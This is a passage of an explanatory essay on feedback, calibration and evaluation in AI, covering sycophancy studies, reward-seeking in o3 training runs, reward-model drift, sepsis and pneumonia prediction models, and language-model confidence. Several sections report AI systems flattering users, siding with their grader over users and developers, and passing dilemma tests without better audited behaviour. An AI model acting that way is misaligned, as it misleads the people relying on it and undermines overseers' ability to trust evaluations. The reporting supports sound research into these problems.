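Extra time helps less if people prefer the wrong kind of answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering responses as better and trusted them more. Training a model on ratings like these puts it in what Hogarth calls a wicked environment, because the ratings reward flattery and more ratings from the same people would not remove the bias.

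A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This was a single run, and real conflicts between grader and user are rarely so explicit. Still, the result complicates the hope that practice on checkable tasks will improve judgment elsewhere. A habit of pleasing the grader does no harm when only correct answers earn a reward, but it may carry over to tasks where the grader can be fooled, and there it does harm.

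### Truthful comparisons and wrong probabilities

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a judge who always tells the truth. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object it must not touch. Each push has 12 possible outcomes, defined by where the cube ends up, whether it falls and whether there is contact with the protected object. They ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, control delay and position error, so they knew exactly how often each outcome occurs. They then trained a small language model on these frequencies. On new layouts, its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points.

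They then continued the training with comparisons, in which a judge considered two possible outcomes of a simulated push and picked the one closer to what had happened. This training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 cases. About half of that, 17 to 21 points in the main runs, went to physically impossible outcomes, in which the cube had dropped below the table top and was also still on the table.

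This happens because an outcome can win comparisons without being likely. Suppose a cube ends up on the left of a table half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", left wins if the cube went left. If the cube went right, middle wins because it is closer. So middle wins half of its comparisons with left and, for the same reason, half of those with right. Training applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the model's own probabilities, so the predicted chance of A beating B is pA / (pA + pB). Under this formula, outcomes that beat each other equally often must have equal probabilities. The model will therefore end up giving the middle a probability of one third, even though every verdict was correct.

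More comparisons don't reduce the error, because it isn't random. The shift was 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation and 38 to 43 points with 64 or more. Before the training, Shi and colleagues calculated that the shift would settle at about 38 points.

They also trained three control versions, which put at most 1.4 points on outcomes that never occurred. One learned from the outcomes themselves and another from outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions. The third learned from the same comparisons as the distorted model, but with a training rule that accounted for how the judge chose between outcomes. The comparisons therefore contained the right information, and the distortion came from the usual training rule.

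The distorted model still nearly always identified the most likely outcome. But in one situation it put the chance of an accident at 37% when the true figure was 20%. With the safety threshold chosen for the original model, it wrongly rejected the push in about 13% of situations, up from 2%. Resetting the threshold fixed this, but that requires knowing the true frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. The harm to its decisions also depended on the impossible outcomes, all of which counted as accidents. When those were removed from the list of options, the model still gave nearly 30 points to outcomes that never occurred, but its decisions were hardly worse on average.

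This experiment used one simulated task and one small model, and the training left out a term that developers often include to keep a model close to its starting point. It doesn't show how far off an ordinary chatbot's probabilities are. But it shows that honest feedback can damage an accurate model, which no one would have expected from Wei's list or the 2009 conditions.

### A judge that fell behind

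Accurate feedback is sometimes too expensive to use for every attempt. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to the training of smaller language models. The only sure way to test a proposal is to carry out the training. They estimate that doing this for the 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning run would cost over $16 million. Instead, they gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments, had it predict the result of each proposal, and used the predictions as rewards.

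To test how reliable these rewards were, the researchers actually carried out some of the proposals at several stages of the training. They checked whether the judge had correctly placed each one above or below the average of a small group, which random guessing would get right half the time. One judge kept its original 100 records throughout, while the other received new experimental results from time to time.

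| Training step | Fixed judge: agreement with real results | Fixed judge: rewarded proposals that were really below average | Updated judge: agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 18% | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 46% | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 55% | 0.62 |

At step 16 both judges still had the same records, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.68 must be due to chance. The fixed judge later declined by much more than that.

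Reinforcement learning shifted the proposals toward those the fixed judge rated highly, including those it overrated. One proposal changed how much text a type of model called NanoChat processes between updates to its parameters. None of the judge's records covered this change. The judge predicted an improvement, but the change made the models worse, and by step 64 it appeared in 79% of the suggestions for NanoChat. As overrated proposals like this become more common, a judge can end up doing worse than a coin toss.

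For the updated judge, Lin and colleagues carried out 31 highly rated proposals after step 16, seven of which included the NanoChat change. Five of those seven did worse than the standard method. With these results in its records, the judge began to penalise the change, which fell to 8% of suggestions. To check that the new records were responsible, the researchers had the judge rank the same late proposals with and without them. It put 61% of pairs in the right order with the new records and 44% with only the old ones.

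When the researchers ran the same number of real experiments on randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the trained model's average improvement was over a third smaller. Random tests often missed the proposals that the judge was overrating, which training was about to reinforce.

The resulting skill carried over to a nearby task. In a separate run, the researchers left one family of language models out of the training, and the trained model's proposals for that family improved results more than twice as much as GPT-6 Sol's did. But on NanoChat, the trained model's average proposal still made results slightly worse.

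### Practice in ethical judgment

Ethical judgment is much harder to check than a training run. Developers have to write test cases, and a model may learn the cases without learning the judgment. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. One test used fictional dilemmas in which the model could misbehave. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour, so the training would have looked successful without those audits.

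Other kinds of training generalised better. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. A plausible explanation is that this material covered the reasons for good conduct and a wide range of situations, while the direct training covered one kind of situation thoroughly.

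This is some of the better evidence that training can improve judgment on cases unlike those in the training data. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Speed, accuracy and independence

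Fast feedback seems to matter less for a network than for a person. A nurse who hears years later how an infant fared may no longer remember the cues, but engineers can store a case for a network and pair it with its outcome whenever the outcome becomes known. FourCastNet, for example, learned from decades-old storms. Fast checks do make more practice possible, which helps to explain the rapid progress in mathematics and code, but a network can learn the wrong lesson from them just as quickly. Lin and colleagues' fixed judge quickly rated thousands of proposals and became worse than useless. About a hundred slow experiments on the proposals it rated highest were enough to prevent that.

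The accuracy of the feedback matters most, but it is easy to measure at the wrong time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators and the fixed judge both became less accurate during training, as the model's answers changed. A developer therefore needs to know how well the reward matches the real goal on the model's current answers, because a figure from before training may be far too optimistic. The robot experiment also shows that accurate verdicts can still produce an inaccurate reward if the training rule interprets them incorrectly.

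Independence is valuable mainly because it protects the accuracy of feedback. A model can learn to persuade a reader or exploit a reward model, but it can't affect whether a storm happens. Independence alone isn't enough, since the model in the robot experiment had no influence over the judge, and Lean will approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Independence also doesn't have to be complete. The updated judge was a language model and was wrong about a third of the time, but the model it trained improved a great deal because real results kept correcting the judge's worst mistakes.

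Such corrections are possible only where real results eventually arrive. A developer can't run an experiment to test a model's advice on an ethical dilemma or its forecast of politics in thirty years. In such cases, the model's judgment depends on what it carries over from other tasks and on whether the people who rate its answers can distinguish good judgment from answers that merely make a good impression.

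## Medical AI in use: what changes between development and the ward

In medicine, outcomes usually become known, because patients either recover or don't. But a medical AI system's advice can change those outcomes. The cases it is used on can also change without anyone planning it. Sun and colleagues chose which storms to remove from their training data, while a hospital that buys an AI system has to accept whatever differences exist between its patients and those the system was developed on.

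### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both sources and on X-rays from Indiana. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

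A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first score was inflated because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the NIH. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861. A separate network identified which of the two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the source.

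To test whether the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on X-rays from the two hospitals but only 0.641 on those from Indiana, because the hospital was an excellent cue in the training data but useless elsewhere.

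Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and a network could perfectly distinguish X-rays from the two, partly because they used different makes of scanner.

Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. The networks trained at one hospital did about as well in Indiana as on data from their own hospital, and the network trained on both sources had the highest Indiana score of the three. Pooling the data may therefore have helped, even though it made the test on data from the training hospitals misleading.

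### Sepsis alerts

The pneumonia detector was an experiment, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using a model from Epic Systems, a seller of patient-record software, to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had failed to give them antibiotics in time.

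Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, and a model that responds to an antibiotic order can score well on such labels without giving the doctor any new information.

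Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed some of these problems and let each hospital adjust the model to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It did better than the first version at all four health systems, and its accuracy was broadly in line with Epic's own figures this time. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

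| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. That figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all Michigan cases, so the model would have caught about 42% of the total.

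The model was less accurate at the two large referral centres, Michigan and Oregon, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people.

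### Why accuracy changes

When a model moves from the developer's data to a ward, several things change at once: the patients differ, the hospital may define the disease differently, and the alerts may change how staff behave. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests by outsiders. Any of these changes could have contributed to that spread, and observing a model in use isn't enough to separate their effects.

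In a silent test, the model runs but staff don't see its scores, so the scores can't affect care. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way over 198,494 visits at nine hospitals. They evaluated the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, so the choice of definition alone can change the AUC by 0.09.

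Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model was relying on signs that doctors were already worried. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. However, a different measure of accuracy improved, and the AUC did not fall when they left out predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. The model may rely partly on doctors' suspicions, but these results are inconclusive.

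Staff at the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study could see the alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert can increase its own chance of being counted as correct. A patient whom both the model and the doctors miss is never counted as a case. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change when the new model replaced the old one. But the old model had also been raising alerts, so this comparison wouldn't reveal an effect that both versions had.

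### Predictions that make themselves true

The consequences are worse when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, and the model can't learn this from old records in which every patient received it.

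Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones:

1. At first the hospital treats everyone. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive.
2. The model predicts that the slow group will survive and the fast group will die. It is right about 60 patients in each group, or 60% overall.
3. The hospital stops treating the fast group, and now only 20 of them survive. Sixty of the slow group still survive, since radiotherapy made no difference to them.
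4. The model is now right about 60 patients in the slow group and 80 in the fast group, or 70% overall. Its AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71, and 20 more people have died.

Using a model can also help patients while lowering its accuracy. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the hospital had previously treated nobody and used the model to find patients who needed help. It would have treated the fast group and saved 20 people. The model's accuracy would have fallen from 70% to 60%, and a manager who watched only that figure might have switched it off.

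Checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model gave the fast group a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has done no good. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients to whom treatment made no difference.

These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme. They don't estimate how often this happens in real hospitals, though they note that doctors use survival scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treatment they expect to be futile. Like the typhoid physician, a hospital that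 acts on such a score may help produce the outcomes that seem to confirm it.

A forecast of survival can affect who survives. Computer scientists call the general problem performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied it mathematically in 2020 and defined a stable prediction. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that a stable prediction matches the outcomes that follow when people act on it. In the tumour example, a predicted survival rate of 20% is stable for the fast group, because the hospital responds by withholding treatment and 20% then survive. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proves that accurate predictions are always possible in such settings, but adds that they are often undesirable.

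### Monitoring and retraining

If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts admitting older patients, retraining on recent cases can fill the gap in the model's training data, provided someone records the outcomes reliably. Retraining can do harm if the model has influenced those outcomes. In the tumour example, it would lower the predicted survival of the fast group from 40% to 20%. The model would be calibrated again, and the decision to withhold treatment would look better justified than before.

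*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example involving a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives certain stem-cell transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining, the model gives such patients no chance. Like Robin Hogarth's hiring manager, the hospital gets no feedback on the people it turns away, so even if the machine improves enough to save these patients, its new records will never show it.

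Retraining can also make a working model worse. Suppose a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, and staff treat the patient in time to prevent it. In the records, the warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on those records could learn that the same signs are harmless and stop giving the warning, unless its training takes the treatment into account.

One remedy is to record what staff did and to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Records from both periods in the tumour example would show that 40% of the fast group survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it, which would reverse the hospital's policy. This works only if treated and untreated patients are otherwise comparable. Doctors usually choose whom to treat for reasons that also affect survival, and the records may omit some of them. Balcarcel and colleagues say that data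 from randomised trials are best for training such models.

Hospitals can also monitor deaths and treatment rates in important groups of patients, and how often staff follow the model's advice. But other things change over time too, so a fall in deaths after a hospital introduces a model may have another cause. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. They criticise American and European regulators for concentrating on predictive performance.

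Randomised trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. But studies without randomisation can be hard to trust. In one study of a sepsis alert system, deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose care team confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) points out that teams may respond faster when a patient is more obviously infected or the shift is better staffed, and both could affect survival regardless of the alert.

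### Trials with patients

Randomised trials have found some clear benefits. One in Thailand tested a sepsis alert in an emergency department. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of those receiving standard care. Faster treatment could plausibly reduce deaths, but these figures don't show whether it did.

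Breast screening provides stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the system in the AI group used risk scores to decide whether one or two should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, enough to establish that AI support was no worse. Screening with AI support also caught a larger share of cancers. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

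Conditions in this trial were favourable for skilled judgment. Mammograms are fairly standard images, and a cancer that screening misses will often become apparent later, so the feedback doesn't depend entirely on what the radiologist or the AI system concluded. Radiologists still read every image, so the trial is evidence about radiologists working with AI, not about AI working alone.

Language models have a much broader task in primary care, and an exam can't show how clinicians will use the models' advice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool comments on the notes of clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which staff had used an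 early version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits but contained something potentially harmful in 7.8%.

Some mistakes came from unfamiliar local details. The model read "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of 115 cases, though follow-up found no patients harmed by it. There were safety concerns about the clinicians' first notes in 37% of visits, and the tool helped reduce the risk in 118 visits.

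A later version displayed its advice automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more.

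Reviewers judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI group's notes, and antibiotic spending was slightly lower. But the tool gives clinicians feedback on those notes as they write them, so better notes are weaker evidence of better care than better patient recovery would be. Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect.

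The way clinicians used the advice may have limited its effect. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated about 92% of its responses as fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The reviewers judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. A newer model might give better advice, but patients would benefit only if clinicians could tell when to act on it.

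## Tests of confidence: whether a model can tell when its judgment is unreliable

A confidence score beside each piece of advice from the Penda Health tool might have helped clinicians decide which advice to follow, if bad advice got lower scores. Kahneman and Klein doubted that human experts can supply such a score, because experts are better at noticing unusual cases than at identifying what their judgments rest on. A model might be worse than experts at noticing unusual cases, but it might be better at identifying what its judgments rest on, because its developers can compare its confidence with its results over thousands of cases and inspect the numbers inside it.

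### The level of confidence and the ranking

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers group its answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

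Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. On familiar cases, 88 of the first hundred and 61 of the second are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 2 points and 1 point, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 1.5 points. On unfamiliar cases, the model gives the same confidence levels, but only 60 and 45 answers are right. The gaps are now 30 and 15 points, and the error is 22.5 points.

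Even then, the confidence is useful, because the answers at 90% are right more often than those at 60%. With ties counting as half, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones falls from 0.68 to 0.58, which is still better than chance. Someone with time to check only half the answers would find more errors by starting with those at 60%. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between its answers.

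In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its ability to resolve open conjectures in geometric analysis, but that its confidence still helped predict which ones it would resolve. They asked the model to list conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average confidence was 62%, so if it had been well calibrated, it would have resolved about 54 of them. It resolved 9, or 10%, and its calibration error was 51 points. However, its confidence ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71 (chance is 0.5). It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

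Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, especially since some of the solved problems were closely related, but the gap in level is far too large to be bad luck. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first reduction of a problem for a full proof.

### Distorted images and unknown bacteria

The first large test of confidence on unfamiliar cases used image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. A network's confidence was the probability it gave to its top answer.

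As the distortion increased, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method tested. The table gives calibration errors, in points, for three of the methods. The median is the middle value across all the distorted test sets, and a quarter of the sets had errors above the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
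| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, rescaled | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ten networks, averaged | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Rescaling uses a set of familiar images to find a single number that raises or lowers all the network's confidence. It worked well on images like those but much less well on heavily distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of ten networks that started training from different random numbers was more robust, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A larger single network did no better, so the gain probably came from combining networks that make different mistakes.

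All the distorted images still belonged to categories the networks had been trained on. Most methods failed badly when an image belonged to none of them. Networks trained on handwritten digits, for example, gave confident answers about pictures of letters. In a more realistic test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. The classifiers could not answer "none of these", so low confidence was the only possible sign that a sequence came from an unfamiliar class, but their confidence was often high.

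### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether three early language models gave well-calibrated probabilities when answering questions. They found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

The results were more encouraging two years later. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and worse calibrated, much as a similar change lowered scores on the medical exam that Bedi and colleagues altered. The models could also judge their own answers. When the prompt contained examples of the task, answers that a model rated as more likely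 true than false were right much more often than its answers overall. Showing a model several of its own attempts at a question improved its judgment of any one of them.

Kadavath and colleagues then trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would get the answer right. They had it attempt each question 30 times and trained an extra output to predict the share of successes. One version learned only from trivia questions and another from four kinds of task. This table shows how well each version separated questions the model could usually answer from those it couldn't:

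| Task | AUC after training on trivia | AUC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School mathematics problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

How well a model can judge its own reliability therefore also depends on what its training covered. The version trained on trivia did better than chance on every task, so it learned something general, but it was much weaker on three of the four new ones. In arithmetic it ranked questions very well, yet its Brier score was 0.194, worse than the 0.042 of the version trained on arithmetic. Its confidence on new tasks was mostly too low, so unfamiliar cases don't always cause overconfidence.

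The extra output may also reflect which questions are hard for any model rather than which ones this model can answer. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

### What current models report

Most users can't add an output to a model, so they have to ask it how sure it is. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked this of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident about difficult logic problems and underconfident about easy science questions.

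To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess would be right to within a set number of years. The true chance came from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on this test, compared with 15 points for the other six.

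People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder, so it doesn't need a psychological explanation. As a result, confidence can match accuracy on average across a mixed test but still be too high on the hardest questions, which often include unfamiliar ones.

For three of the models, the researchers also compared stated confidence with an internal measure, the probability the model gave to the token for its answer. The two were about equally well calibrated, though stated confidence was often slightly better. The comparison was not quite fair to the internal measure, because the models had written out their reasoning first. Once the reasoning names an answer, the model will give that answer a high probability whether or not the reasoning is sound. *Distilling Self-Consistency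 into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the opposite result for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small. These models stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, and their internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence did.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. A person who guessed at random among the four options and always gave 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

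A quarter of these questions were impossible to answer without a specific observation, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models generally gave their answers to these questions 25% confidence, the closest result in these tests to an expert noticing that a case is outside their knowledge. But the missing information is obvious in a question about a kiosk, and the limits of a model's knowledge are not obvious when it judges a scan from a new hospital or a conjecture with a hidden difficulty.

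Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, in a test of answering questions from evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify an answer by its author's age. For five of them, confidence had no useful relation to accuracy or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed so much between models that it was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. This was only one task, but few models are likely to have had much practice at it, and a user would have had no other sign that the confidence was unreliable.

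### How training rewards guessing

A language model's first stage of training favours calibration, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and scores worse if they are consistently too high or too low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage but less so after reinforcement learning.

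Kadavath and colleagues saw similar damage in models trained on human preferences, but softening all the probabilities by the same fixed amount largely repaired it on three tests. The training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. More intensive training might do harm that such a simple correction can't undo.

The reward may be part of the problem. Michael and colleagues point out that people may prefer answers that sound sure, in which case training on their preferences teaches the model to sound sure. Kalai and colleagues argue that automatic scoring has a similar effect. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 10% chance of being right should guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

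They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points:

- A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline.
- A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. It explains well why a model might guess even when it has a good internal estimate of its chances. But a better scoring rule can't help much if the estimate is wrong. A model that is 62% confident but right only 10% of the time, as with the open conjectures, would still answer far too often.

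### Ways to flag an unfamiliar case

Engineers can try to detect that a case is unusual instead of relying on the model's confidence in its answer. One method measures how far the case is from the training data, for instance by using a second model to estimate how probable such an input is. But this measure may respond to irrelevant features. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates don't reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data. Measuring distance also misses cases that look ordinary but now need a different answer, as with the spam filter.

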